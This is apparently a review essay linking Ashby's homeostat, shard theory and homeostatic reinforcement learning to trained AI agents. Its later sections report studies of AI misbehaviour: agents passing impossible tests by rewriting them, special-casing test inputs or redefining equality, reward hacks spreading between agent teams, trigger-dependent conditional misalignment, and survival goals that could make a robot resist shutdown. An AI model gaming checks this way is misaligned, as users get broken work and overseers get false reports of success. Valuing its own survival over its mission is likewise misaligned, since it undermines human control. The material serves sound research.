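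A simplified version of Brown and Young's model explains why. Suppose an object's value to the agent is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape, and training raises both equally until the total reaches 4. Training on a red diamond gives red 2 and diamond 2. A red cross is then already worth 2, so training on red crosses adds only 2 more, which gives red 3 and cross 1. The agent now prefers diamonds to crosses of the same colour, although crosses were its latest goal. Reversing the two stages would make it prefer crosses. A model that ignored the order predicted the agents' choices almost as well, so the real effects of order were smaller than this example suggests.

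These findings support the idea that an agent's values depend on its history. But Brown and Young also gave each object a single score for each agent, and these scores predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.7% of the pairs left out of the calculation. The training did not require such consistency, which looks more like a utility function than a set of competing influences. The two descriptions may be compatible, since each choice frequency came from 100 mazes, which averages out distance and other features of the context. An agent could have a stable average ranking of cheese and corners while its choice in a particular maze depended on which was nearer.

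Training a language model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested three common remedies, including mixing in harmless data and further training on good behaviour. The treated models could pass standard evaluations and still behave badly when the input contained certain triggers. Shard theory would predict this, but so would any theory in which a network can learn to respond differently to different inputs.

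### Shards and ultrastable systems

Ashby's theory and shard theory differ on what starts a change. An ultrastable system changes its settings when an essential variable goes outside its limits, whereas in shard theory, reward mainly strengthens whatever led to success.

A jump in the homeostat replaces the whole field and usually destroys the old adaptation. Reinforcement adjusts many influences slightly and may hardly affect inactive ones, so old goals can persist beside new ones, as they did in Brown and Young's mazes. The difference is one of degree, since networks sometimes forget old tasks and Ashby's loosely joined systems can keep old adaptations. A shard that is usually inactive is rather like a group of Ashby's part-functions during a period when they stay constant.

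In the homeostat, the relays that respond at 45 degrees are a physical counterpart of the limits. An engineer could find them and change the angle, which would change what the machine searches for. But the homeostat contains no representation of a state it is heading towards. The maze network does have channels that track the cheese, and an engineer can redirect the mouse by editing them, though nothing in the network needs to correspond to the reward, which the training program supplied from outside.

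The two systems therefore fail differently in a new environment. When the maze network goes to an empty corner, nothing inside it registers a failure. Its weights no longer change, so it will make the same mistake in the next maze. An ultrastable mouse with food as an essential variable would get hungry, and its settings would start to jump. But it would be searching blindly and might starve before it found settings that worked. The maze network used its old skills at once and still reached the cheese in most mazes.

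Both theories imply that a system need not pursue the signal that selects its behaviour, as with Mowrer's rat and Turner's litter robot. In an ultrastable system, that signal keeps operating, so if the rat's pedal stopped working, the shock would set off a new search. But once engineers finish training a network and fix its weights, reward can no longer correct the influences it produced.

### Vague boundaries and merging shards

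Critics complain that nobody has defined a shard precisely or found a procedure for listing the shards in a network. It's unclear, for example, whether the baby has one shard for juice or separate ones for pouches and bottles. The 11 cheese channels are the nearest thing to an identified shard, but Mini and colleagues picked them out by eye and knew they had missed some circuits. Turner responded largely by giving up theoretical writing for experiments, which seems reasonable, though the experiments so far haven't produced a definition.

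Critics also complain that shard theory makes few predictions of its own. Some readers think it restates the common view that networks are bundles of heuristics, or older models of the mind as many parts. Its defenders answer that one can't invent a shard to explain just any behaviour, because each shard must come from past reinforcement. They add that the theory's account of human values would be wrong if evolution had built in most values directly. But when critics point out that political attitudes are partly heritable, defenders reply that genes may affect how people learn without specifying what they come to value. That may be true, but it makes the theory harder to test. Brown and Young's model of artificial agents does better. They fitted it only to agents trained on one goal, and it then predicted the preferences of agents trained on two. However, the model owes more to an older theory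 of animal conditioning than to shard theory.

Shards might also be only a stage in an agent's development. For example, a person might have one influence towards sweets and another towards health, and the second, which can plan, might lead the person home by a route that avoids the sweet shop. The influence towards sweets is then seldom active and gets little reinforcement, so it fades, and the influence that can plan gains control. An agent that reflected on its remaining conflicts might also settle on fixed trade-offs between its shards, as the coherence arguments suggest it should, and these would amount to a utility function. Turner has discussed this possibility and doesn't rule it out, though some critics think that shard theorists have neglected it. Even if it happens, the utility function would depend on which shards the agent had when they merged, so nobody could infer it from the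 reward.

An ultrastable system could not merge its ways of behaving like this, because only one combination of settings is active at a time, and a rejected combination no longer affects what the system does.

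## Homeostatic reinforcement learning

Shard theory takes reward as given, whereas homeostatic reinforcement learning is a theory of what makes an outcome rewarding. It holds that an outcome is rewarding to the degree that it brings the body closer to its set points. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed the theory in 2011, and *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) is their fullest statement of it. The theory combines older models of bodily regulation with reinforcement learning. Models of bodily regulation explain why a cold animal tries to get warm, but not how it learns the series of actions that leads to warmth. Reinforcement learning explains how it could learn the series, but the modeller has to decide what counts as reward.

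### Reward as a fall in drive

The internal state is a list of bodily quantities, such as blood glucose, temperature and water, and each has a set point. If *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on are the distances of these quantities from their set points, the drive is

*D* = (*d*₁<sup>*n*</sup> + *d*₂<sup>*n*</sup> + …)<sup>1/*m*</sup>

where *n* and *m* are constants that the modeller chooses. With both equal to 2, *D* is the ordinary straight-line distance from the ideal state. The reward for a step is the fall in drive over that step:

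*r*<sub>*t*</sub> = *D*<sub>*t*</sub> − *D*<sub>*t*+1</sub>

Keramati and Gutkin prefer *n* to be larger than *m*, and both larger than 1, because the drive then rises more and more steeply with distance from the set point. Take *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, so that the drive for a single need is the square of the deviation. An animal that is 5 units short of food gets a reward of 25 − 16 = 9 from one unit, and one that is 2 units short gets 4 − 1 = 3. If the second animal is also 5 units short of water, the same unit of food gives it a reward of only about 0.3, because thirst now makes up nearly all of the drive. An animal that is 1 unit short and eats 3 units gets 1 − 4 = −3, because it ends up 2 units past the set point.

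The formula also makes the animal cautious. When the animal is 5 units short, 2 units for certain are worth 16, while an even chance of 4 units or nothing is worth 12 on average. Real animals show some of these patterns. For example, rats work harder for food when they are hungrier, and hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

In the 1940s, the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that motivation is based on reducing drives. His theory later lost favour, partly because it couldn't explain why people work for money, which reduces no bodily need by itself. Keramati and Gutkin can explain this, because a reinforcement learner comes to value whatever reliably leads to reward.

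### Why it doesn't pay to get hungry

If relief is rewarding, an agent might make itself hungry in order to enjoy eating. Whether this pays depends on discounting. A learner that discounts counts a reward as worth γ times as much for each step of delay, where γ is a number below 1. Its total reward is

(*D*₀ − *D*₁) + γ(*D*₁ − *D*₂) + γ²(*D*₂ − *D*₃) + …

Each later drive occurs twice in this sum. *D*₁ occurs as −*D*₁ and as +γ*D*₁, which together make −(1 − γ)*D*₁. In the same way, *D*₂ contributes −γ(1 − γ)*D*₂. Collecting all the terms gives

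total reward = *D*₀ − (1 − γ)(*D*₁ + γ*D*₂ + γ²*D*₃ + …)

The agent cannot change its starting drive, *D*₀, so as long as γ is below 1, it can raise its total reward only by lowering the discounted sum of its later drives. The policy that collects the most reward therefore also keeps the body closest to its set points, as measured by that sum.

Suppose an agent at its set point lets its drive rise from 0 to 4 and then eats, which brings it back to 0 at the next step. With γ = 0.9, its total discounted reward is −4 + 0.9 × 4 = −0.4, so it would have done better to stay fed. If it waits ten steps to eat, the total is about −2.6. Without discounting, the loss and the gain cancel exactly, so the agent would be indifferent between staying comfortable and nearly starving, provided it finished in the same state.

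Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this explains why animals discount the future at all. The explanation works only if reward is the fall in drive. An animal penalized at every moment in proportion to its drive would have a reason to stay near its set points even without discounting.

Their proof covers paths that end at the set point. The equation also holds for a run that never ends, if the drive stays bounded. When a run stops early, the equation gains a term equal to what the agent would lose if its drive stayed at the final level forever. An agent that dies hungry is scored as if it remained hungry permanently. An agent whose run stops while it is well fed loses nothing, which matters for whether such agents have an incentive to survive.

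The algebra doesn't depend on any facts about bodies. *D* could be the number of unanswered letters on a desk, and an agent rewarded for each fall in that number would keep the desk as clear as it could. The result shows that two ways of scoring behaviour agree, but it isn't evidence that animals have set points or that the brain calculates drive.

In the terms of decision theory, the agent is a utility maximizer with a special reward. Its utility is minus the discounted sum of its drives. One special feature is that the reward depends on the agent's own internal state. Another is that the total has a ceiling, *D*₀, which the agent would reach by going straight to its set points and staying there. (Pihlakas's argument for giving AI systems bounded goals relies on a similar feature.)

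However, the theorem describes the best policy, which training may not produce. As in Turner's example of the litter robot, a network could acquire a tendency to approach red food because red food once reduced its drive, and keep approaching it when it no longer does. Unlike the litter robot, a homeostatic agent usually receives its internal state as an input and could compute the reward from it. Yoshida (2025) suggests that a network with this input and some memory may learn to adjust its behaviour to recent rewards.

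### Taste and overeating

Hull's theory also had difficulty explaining the results of an experiment on thirst. Animals had learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenter then disconnected the green key and made a yellow one deliver the water, either to the mouth or through a tube into the stomach. Animals that drank by mouth switched to the yellow key and stopped pecking once they had drunk enough. Those that received water by tube never switched to the yellow key, even though water delivered by tube also reduces thirst.

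Keramati and Gutkin explain this by assuming that the brain uses taste to estimate, before digestion, how far a mouthful will reduce the drive, and treats that estimate as the reward. Water that bypasses the mouth isn't tasted, so its estimated benefit is zero. An artificial sweetener produces the opposite error, because its taste leads the brain to expect energy that the sweetener doesn't contain.

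This assumption weakens the link between reward and stability, because the agent now maximizes the estimated fall in drive and the equivalence holds only if the estimates are right on average. Ashby's theory has the same weakness, since a signal such as bitterness is only a rough guide to poison.

A reviewer for eLife objected that people overeat and take drugs, which seems to contradict the theory's premise. In the published paper, Keramati and Gutkin model overeating by adding a bonus, *T*, to the reward for very tasty food. If the drive is the square of the deviation and each portion contains *K* units, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by *T*/2*K*. With *T* = 4 and *K* = 1, the agent behaves as if its set point were 2 units higher. In their simulation, agents that started 50 units short of food settled at the set point on ordinary food and above it on tasty food.

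A theory that can add a bonus for every exception risks fitting any result. Some separate evidence supports this bonus, because stimulating opioid receptors in one brain region makes rats eat more fatty food. The calculation also matters to engineers, since any other reward they add to a homeostatic agent may shift the point where it settles.

### Differences from an ultrastable system

In both theories, the targets stay fixed while the behaviour changes. But Ashby's targets are limits, whereas an agent with a set point can earn reward by correcting a slight deviation from it.

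Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment that could tell the two kinds of regulation apart. An animal presses a lever for 1 gram of food, but after an hour each press yields only an eighth of a gram. If the animal eats whenever its reserves fall below a threshold, it will begin to press more often. In a simulation, an agent with a set point first waited for its usual interval, because it still expected a full gram. It then pressed several times in quick succession to get back to the set point, and afterwards settled into a steady rate.

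The contrast between set points and limits is still partly a design choice, because the drive can be zero throughout a permitted range and rise only outside it. The equivalence holds for this drive too. The agent has nothing to correct inside the range, although it may still act to avoid leaving it.

The two systems differ more in how they learn. Yoshida (2018), in *Homeostatic Agent for General Environment*, starts from Ashby's homeostats and observes that they couldn't be scaled up because they searched for their settings at random. Yoshida replaces the random search with reinforcement learning, and has the agent maximize its probability of surviving over many steps instead of requiring it to keep essential variables within limits. The simulated agents learned to eat food and avoid poison, some from visual input. They improve gradually because each reward carries information about which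 actions helped. They also don't have to change their settings whenever their needs change, because the network receives the internal state as an input. The same weights can send the agent towards water when it is thirsty and towards food when it is hungry.

A homeostatic learner can also act before anything has gone wrong. In one experiment, rats received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. Their temperature fell markedly on the first day, but this effect gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the cue came without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. The rats had evidently learned to warm themselves in advance. When Keramati and Gutkin simulated the experiment, their agent learned the same response, because warming up at the cue reduced the total deviation. The homeostat, which changes its settings only after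 a failure, could not learn this in the same way.

An agent that looks ahead can even benefit from increasing a deviation for a time. The review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) gives fever as an example. A raised temperature is itself an error, but it helps to bring the immune system back to normal, so the total error over time may be smaller. If the fever passed a critical state, an ultrastable system would treat it as a failure and start to change settings that were working.

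Learning from experience is dangerous when some experiences are fatal, but Keramati and Gutkin argue that their agent avoids extreme states without visiting them. In their simulation, an agent starts 30 units from its set point and moves one unit up or down on each trial, initially at random. It is unlikely to go far in one direction without turning back, and each time it returns to a state, earlier penalties make it less likely to move outward. Over a million trials, one agent never got more than 40 units from the set point. Among 100,000 agents given 1,500 trials each, the largest deviation was 61 units.

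This result depends on an environment where every step is small and reversible. One mouthful of tasteless poison would kill such an agent, just as it would kill one of Ashby's animals.

### One learner or several

An agent with several needs can combine them into one drive, as in Keramati and Gutkin's formula, or give each need its own learner. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues compared these designs in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022). They used a grid world with four resources, each concentrated in a different corner. The agent started in the centre and could see only the nine squares around it. Its four internal levels started at 0.5, and each had a set point of 5. The levels fell by 0.004 at every step, so an agent that stayed in one corner would satisfy one need while the other three got worse. Each agent had a single life of 30,000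 steps to learn.

The single learner was one network, trained on the fall in combined drive. The modular agent had four smaller networks, each trained on the fall in one drive. The two designs had the same total number of adjustable weights, about 1.09 million. At each step, each of the modular agent's networks scored the four possible moves. The agent added up the scores for each move and normally took the move with the highest total.

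Reinforcement learners usually begin with a period of mostly random moves, so that they don't settle too early on a poor habit. When Dulberg and colleagues varied this period from 1 to 10,000 steps, the single learner did better with longer periods. With a period of only one step, the modular agent did at least as well as the best single learners. Dulberg and colleagues think this is because acting on what one module has learned gives the other modules new data. When the agent goes to a corner for water, the food module gets data from places it would not have sent the agent to.

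Halfway through another set of runs, they fixed one of the four internal levels at 20, far above anything the networks had encountered before. The modular agent kept the other three levels close to their set points. The single learner lost control of them and didn't clearly recover.

The drive formula may explain part of this failure. Dulberg and colleagues used the exponents *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, so a level stuck 15 units above its set point contributes 225 to the drive. If the agent is also 2 units short of food, eating one unit earns a reward of about 0.03, instead of the 3 it would earn if the other level were at its set point. The single learner's reward for meeting its other needs had almost vanished, whereas each module's reward was unaffected. A single learner whose drive was the sum of the squared deviations would have kept that reward, so the test doesn't isolate the benefit of separate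 modules.

*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds* (2023), a follow-up from the same group, extended the comparison to more environments. The modular agents again explored without being made to, and coped better when the environment changed. They kept regulating themselves well as the number of conflicting needs increased.

The modular agent is closer to shard theory than the single learner is, because several modules influence each move. It also may not maximize a single total. Each module learns the value of a move as if it would also control every later move, which is false whenever the other modules' scores outweigh its own. The sum of the four scores therefore may not equal the move's true value for the whole agent. Evidence that this design regulates a body better in some environments is also evidence that successful regulation doesn't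 require an exact utility maximizer.

### Simulated bodies

Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, simulated a four-legged robot that had to control the force at eight joints, twenty times a second. In a grid world, by contrast, the designer provides moves such as "up" and "left". The robot lived in a walled field with ten red and ten blue food balls. Each ball raised one of two internal nutrient levels by 0.1, and both levels fell slowly all the time. Each level had a set point of 0, and the robot "died" if either went above 1 or below −1. Without food, a robot that started at its set points would last about five and a half minutes.

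The reward was 100 times the fall in drive, with small deductions for leaning and for using force. A robot that was 0.3 short of the red nutrient would earn 100 × (0.3² − 0.2²) = 5 for eating a red ball. It got no reward for walking or for approaching food, so it had to learn these as ways of reducing its drive. Because of the deductions, the robot was not trained purely to regulate its internal state, but the deductions did not depend on where it went or what it ate.

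Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues wanted to know whether such robots would eat as animals do over long periods. Biologists study this by offering animals a single food with an unsuitable mixture of nutrients, and different species follow different rules for how much of it to eat. Suppose an animal needs 10 units each of red and blue, but its only food contains two units of red for each unit of blue. It can get as near as possible to both targets by eating 12 red and 6 blue. It can eat until its surplus of red equals its shortage of blue, at about 13.3 red and 6.7 blue. Or it can ignore red and eat until it has enough blue, at 20 red and 10 blue.

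The robots reproduced all three patterns. The pattern they followed depended on the simulated metabolism, for instance whether the body could use a surplus of one nutrient to replace the other. Changing the weight of each need in the drive could also shift the pattern.

Ashby's model has no equivalent of these compromises. If the limits allowed a deviation of only 1 unit from each target, no amount of the unbalanced food would keep every variable within its limits, and an ultrastable system would keep changing its settings until something else changed or it died. An agent with a graded drive can tell which failure is less bad, but somebody has to weigh the needs against each other, as with a utility function.

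The choice of reward also affects how well agents learn. *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida et al., 2021) compared several definitions from earlier work and found that rewarding the fall in drive worked best. Penalizing the drive itself at each step favours the same behaviour if the agent lives forever, but if death ends the run, it also ends the penalties, so a hungry agent may score higher by dying early. When the reward is the fall in drive, an agent gets the same total reward whether it dies hungry or stays equally hungry forever.

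By July 2025, when Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin finished their review, researchers had trained homeostatic agents on camera images and continuous movement, and had begun testing the method on physical robots. The theory still covers only rewards that correspond to a regulated bodily quantity. Keramati and Gutkin left open how to explain the rewards of novelty and company, though the review mentions recent evidence that the brain may regulate social contact in a similar way to bodily quantities.

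A newer test environment uses Ashby's term in its name, "Essential Variables in Autonomous and Adaptive Agents" (EVAAA). It is a three-dimensional virtual world with predators, obstacles, changing temperatures, and day and night. Agents have to keep satiation, hydration, body temperature and damage within viable ranges, and then face situations they did not meet in training. The same South Korean group, working with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, published a broader proposal called "interoceptive AI" in August 2026. According to AlphaGalileo's *A Life-Inspired Framework for More Autonomous and Adaptive AI*, the agent's internal state would influence its reward, what it attends to and how fast it learns.

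### Feeding a partner

An agent that looks after its own body has no evident reason to look after anyone else's. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) tested what would lead such an agent to look after others. The idea came from experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh.

In the simplest version, one agent has food and its partner can only wait. Each has an energy level that is either high or low. At every step, the agent with the food either eats, which makes its own energy high, or passes the food, which makes its partner's energy high. An agent with high energy that doesn't eat has a one in ten chance of dropping to low. If either agent stays low for ten steps in a row, the run ends for both.

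Yoshida and Man compared four conditions. In the first, the agent with the food had only its own drive and no information about its partner. In the second, it could also see its partner's energy level. In the third, it couldn't see the level, but half of its partner's drive was added to its own. In the fourth, it could see the level and also had the added drive.

The agents learned to feed their partners only in the two conditions with the added drive. Without that drive, seeing that the partner was starving made no difference. When the drives were coupled, agents that couldn't see their partner's state passed food very often, as a precaution, while agents that could see it passed food more selectively, when the partner was low. The results were similar when the agents had to carry food along a corridor or across an open field.

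The result follows from the drive values Yoshida and Man chose, about 0.05 for high energy and 3.0 for low. Without coupling, a well-fed agent gains nothing by passing the food and takes a one in ten chance that its own drive will rise by 2.9. With coupling, feeding a hungry partner reduces the agent's drive by about 1.5, which is worth the risk. Yoshida and Man put the partner's need into the agent's reward, and the agent then learned how to meet it, as one would expect from the equivalence result. The experiment therefore doesn't show that concern for others emerges from self-regulation.

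Yoshida and Man also removed direct access to the partner's state. Each agent now showed an outward "expression", a list of five numbers that depended on its energy level. The agent with the food learned to estimate energy levels from its own expressions and applied this to its partner's. In the corridor, pairs in which the agent used the estimate both as information and as part of its drive lasted about 2,800 steps on average. Pairs in which the agent used it only as information lasted about 340, roughly as long as a partner survives without food. Pairs in which the agent had not been trained to read expressions, so that its estimates were more or less arbitrary, still lasted over 1,100 steps, and Yoshida and Man have no full explanation for this.

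An agent that relies on expressions is open to the same error as an animal that relies on taste. If it could change its partner's expression without feeding the partner, the change would still count as relief. Agents in this experiment could not manipulate their partners this way, so it remains unknown whether a more capable agent would.

### Survival as a goal

The main worry about homeostatic agents is that their designers give them survival as a goal. A robot that has to keep its battery charged always has a reason to protect the battery, whatever its users want, whereas a robot that fetches coffee has a reason to stay switched on only while there is coffee to fetch. Yoshida's 2018 agents are the clearest case, because they maximize their probability of survival.

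Agents rewarded for falls in drive are a more complicated case. In Yoshida and Man's first experiment, an agent that let its partner starve also ended its own run, yet the uncoupled agents did not learn to prevent this. The derivation suggests that this is because an agent loses nothing if its run stops while it is well fed, so the reward gave it no reason to prolong its own existence. Such an agent avoids deprivation, and it avoids death mainly because most ways of dying involve deprivation first.

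That is only partly reassuring. Hunger, cold and damage come before most deaths, so an agent that avoids them will usually act as if it wanted to survive. It may also prepare well in advance. In *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025), simulated agents that minimized homeostatic errors and movement effort began to plan ahead when resources were sparse. A robot's response to being switched off would depend on whether its training counted the time spent off as an end or as a long period without charge.

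Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio argued in 2019 that an intelligent machine in an unpredictable world should have its own survival as a goal. They proposed building robots from soft, easily damaged materials with many sensors, so that the robots would have something like feelings about the state of their bodies. In their view, a machine that can be harmed has a basis for judging situations its designers did not foresee, and its actions matter to the machine itself.

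Yoshida and Man define the vulnerability such a machine would need as a feedback loop in which a worse internal state makes it harder for the agent to improve that state. In their open-field experiment, an agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can no longer move, so it can't fetch the food that would save it. This gives "essential" a more definite meaning than it had in the homeostat. But most of the simulated agents are vulnerable only in a limited sense. When the four-legged robot dies, for example, the program starts a new run with the same network.

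The case for artificial vulnerability is strongest for robots that work far from human help, and for them self-preservation often serves the goals people set. AlphaGalileo's account of interoceptive AI gives the example of a planetary rover that suspends its work when its battery gets too low, because a rover that has stopped working can't finish the mission. The two goals conflict when the mission requires losing the rover, as in a final descent into a crater it can't climb out of. A rover without needs would descend if instructed, but a homeostatic rover would do so only if its designers had made the mission count for more than its battery. The food-sharing experiment suggests that the rover would not learn to value the mission unless they had built the mission into its drive.

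## Whether trained AI systems have essential variables

The designers of a homeostatic agent choose its essential variables and write them into its reward. Most AI systems have no such variable, like a battery level, in their design. If Ashby's model describes them too, something in their training or the software around them must serve as an essential variable. The obvious candidate is the loss or reward computed during training. The weights would then be the settings, the network's ordinary operation the inner loop, and training the outer loop.

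### Ashby as trainer

Ashby made a similar comparison, but with circus animals and house-dogs instead of networks. In one experiment he joined three units of the homeostat and acted as the trainer. He pushed magnet 1 and watched magnet 2. If magnet 2 moved the same way as magnet 1, he punished the machine by forcing magnet 3 past its critical angle, which made the switches move. He had to do this on the first two tests. On the next three, magnet 2 moved the opposite way to magnet 1.

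Ashby treats the trainer as part of the system. The trainer follows a rule fixed in advance, so an obedient assistant or a piece of apparatus could do the job. In his terms, "the trainer punishes a response" means that any setting which produces the response is unstable, because the response leads through the trainer to a critical state.

He also describes an experiment that shows why the feedback matters. Culler and colleagues sounded a tone and shocked a dog's leg, and the dog learned to struggle with its whole body at the tone. They then gave the shock only if the dog did not raise its foot, and its response soon narrowed to a precise bending of the leg.

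The homeostat's own limits concern only the angles of its magnets. The aim that magnet 2 should oppose magnet 1 was in Ashby's rule, not in the machine. If he had stopped enforcing the rule, the trained response would have lasted until some other disturbance changed the switch settings, and nothing would then have prevented the forbidden response from returning. This agrees with Turner's claim that reward need not become the trained agent's goal. But Ashby's experiment used only punishment. He assumed that training by reward was not essentially different, though he admitted that in animals it relies on mechanisms whose properties nobody had yet worked out.

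### How training differs from an outer loop

In reinforcement learning, a grading program determines which outcomes count as success, much as Ashby set the limits for his homeostat's essential variables. The resemblance is weaker in how the settings change. The homeostat tried new settings at random until its essential variables returned to within their limits. Gradient descent calculates which changes should reduce the loss, and an ordinary loss has no threshold at which the changes stop. A language model's loss never reaches zero, because even a perfect predictor of text couldn't be certain of the next word.

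Pass-or-fail rewards are more like the limits on an essential variable. Some training programs have a language model attempt the same task several times and compare each attempt's reward with the group's average. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming task, and each earns 1 for passing and 0 for failing. If six pass, the average is 0.75. The program then makes the passing attempts more probable, each in proportion to its difference of 0.25 from the average, and the failing ones less probable, each in proportion to its difference of 0.75. If all eight pass, every difference is zero and the task no longer changes the model's weights, much as Ashby's search stops at success. But the differences are also zero if all eight fail, so the weights don't change then either, whereas an ultrastable system would change its settings.

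The largest difference comes after release, when the weights usually stay fixed, so even repeated failure at its tasks does not change them. In Ashby's terms, the model then has a single field, as a thermostat does, though a far more complicated one.

Whether a trained system has an outer loop depends on where one draws its boundary, since the network has none by itself but has something like one when combined with the grader and the training program. Even this larger system has an essential variable only in a weak sense, because a bad score doesn't threaten it with breakdown. The score matters because engineers chose to train on it, just as Ashby chose which way magnet 2 should move in his homeostat.

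### Agents that retry until the tests pass

A released model can still be part of a loop in which failure changes something. The program-repairing agent, for example, keeps trying until all the tests pass. Its weights stay fixed, but the code and the text in its input change. The code corresponds to the settings, and a failed test to a critical state.

An agent that retries after an error message is the closest match to Ashby's model in current AI. It meets four of his five conditions for trial and error, including that trials stop at the first success. It fails the fifth, that a new trial be merely different from the last, because the error message usually contains some information about what to change.

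An agent that revises its code until the tests pass may stop at code that doesn't work if the tests don't check everything the user wants. Similarly, Ashby's animals swallow a poison if it doesn't taste bitter.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how often agents do this by making honest success impossible. They took programming tasks from two established benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written specification. In one task, a test required the answer 3 where the specification gave 2. They instructed the models to prioritize the specification and to stop and explain if the tests were wrong, so a model could pass only by cheating.

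On tasks from real software projects, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated in 76% of cases when the researchers changed one expected answer in the tests, and in 54% when they made the tests contradict each other. On short single-file puzzles with one changed answer, it cheated in only 2.9%. Some models mostly rewrote the tests. Others wrote code that recognized a test and returned the expected answer, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison returned true.

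The models didn't need to fail many times before they cheated. When they were allowed up to ten submissions, with feedback after each failure, their average cheating rate on the contradictory software tasks rose only from 33% to 38%. An ultrastable system can find a cheat only after it fails, but these models could read the tests and work out that honest code would fail.

Giving agents another way to end the run made much more difference. In the main experiments, an agent that noticed the contradiction still had to use up its turns. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end the run at once by flagging the task for a human, GPT-5's rate on the contradictory software tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. This fits Ashby's account well. Where a search settles depends on which states can end it, and the flag added one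 that did not require a pass, much as *Stentor* can escape the carmine by swimming away.

The effect of the instructions fits less well. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of contradictory single-file puzzles when the instructions were loosely worded and on 1% when they were strict. The tests were the same, so something besides passing them must also affect where these agents stop.

Something inside the model may also act like what Ashby called irritation. For Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters with each of 171 emotions, and recorded the internal activity pattern typical of each. They then gave the model programming tasks with impossible requirements, such as adding up a list of numbers in far too short a time. In that example, activity in the "desperate" pattern began low, rose after each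 failure and spiked when the model considered a shortcut that worked only on the tests. It fell once the shortcut passed. Across a set of similar tasks, the model cheated more often when researchers artificially strengthened this pattern, and less often when they strengthened the "calm" pattern.

A signal that rises with failure, encourages a change of method and falls when a trial succeeds is close to what Ashby's definition requires. But Anthropic also found that these patterns mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the text the model is producing, rather than a lasting state. When the model writes a story, they follow the characters' feelings. A cat's blood pressure, by contrast, is a property of the cat whatever the cat is attending to.

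### Rejected cheats in teams of agents

If teams of agents worked like an ultrastable system, a cheat would disappear after someone rejected it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) bears on this prediction, with 17 experiments on about 20,000 agents. Each programming problem had a faulty test that correct code would fail, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. Agents using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated in 7% of cases when they worked alone. In teams, they could open a record of their teammates' code, labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

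Rejection was much less effective than one would expect from Ashby's model. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record. In another, a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying only from 96% to 68%.

These results don't strictly contradict Ashby, because his search eliminates only what the system itself has tried, and the agents that copied a rejected cheat had not yet failed with it. The comparison is fairer if we treat the team and its record as one system. That system had tried the cheat, but rejecting it did not eliminate it, because the code stayed where other agents could read it. Unlike the homeostat, which keeps no trace of a setting it has abandoned, a language-model agent keeps its failures in its input, where they can serve as examples.

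Vaid's explanation is roughly that no correct code could pass the faulty test, and the cheat showed the agents a method that did. Seeing six honest teammates fail raised cheating from 0% to 14%, even with no cheat in view. Agents also seem to treat the label as permission. When lone agents read a sentence saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who didn't read it.

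The habit could carry over to a new problem. When agents who had seen an accepted cheat got a new problem with an empty record, 70% of them cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%. Since the weights were fixed throughout, the difference must have come from the accumulated conversation. Text in a model's input can work like one of Ashby's settings, holding behaviour in a pattern for a time. But nothing in the experiment made such a setting jump to another value when it failed.

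The models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted, so a passing test does not influence every trained model equally.

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar spread among agents proving mathematical statements. One agent found that it could make a statement trivially true by redefining its symbols. The platform saved every accepted proof in a shared library, where other agents found the fake proofs.

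### Targets given in words

A user can also state a limit in words and hope that the model treats it as an essential variable. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested this in *BioBlue* with two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Each model did four tasks ten times each, with 100 steps per run. The first task was to hold a quantity near a target while random changes pushed it up and down, and the second was to do this for two independent quantities at once. The other two were to harvest a resource without stopping it from growing back, and to divide effort between two goals with diminishing returns. At every step the program reported the current values and a reward, which in the first two tasks fell if the model overshot a target.

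Both models largely succeeded with one quantity. With two, they often began well and then kept pushing one of them further past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini had let quantity B rise 301 units above its target by step 30. It then added 15 units, then 20, then 25, and at step 98 it added 320. B ended the run 10,978 units too high, while quantity A was only 3 units from its target. In one run of the task with two goals, Claude 3.5 Haiku at first divided its effort fairly evenly, but from step 11 it gave all ten units to the first goal. It finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. An explicit hint to balance the goals helped considerably, though not always.

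Pihlakas and Kuriakose call the failures frequent but give no overall rate, and some runs went well to the end. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that averages would hide the pattern, because the failures begin at different steps and may favour either quantity. That is a good reason to show individual runs, but they could still have counted the failed runs.

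They suggest that the models fall back on maximizing a single quantity when confused. They also suggest a simpler explanation, that the models copy the pattern of their own recent actions. The run that ended 10,978 units too high fits the second explanation better. A text predictor would naturally continue the sequence 15, 20, 25, whereas a model trying to get as much of B as possible would have had no reason to start with 15.

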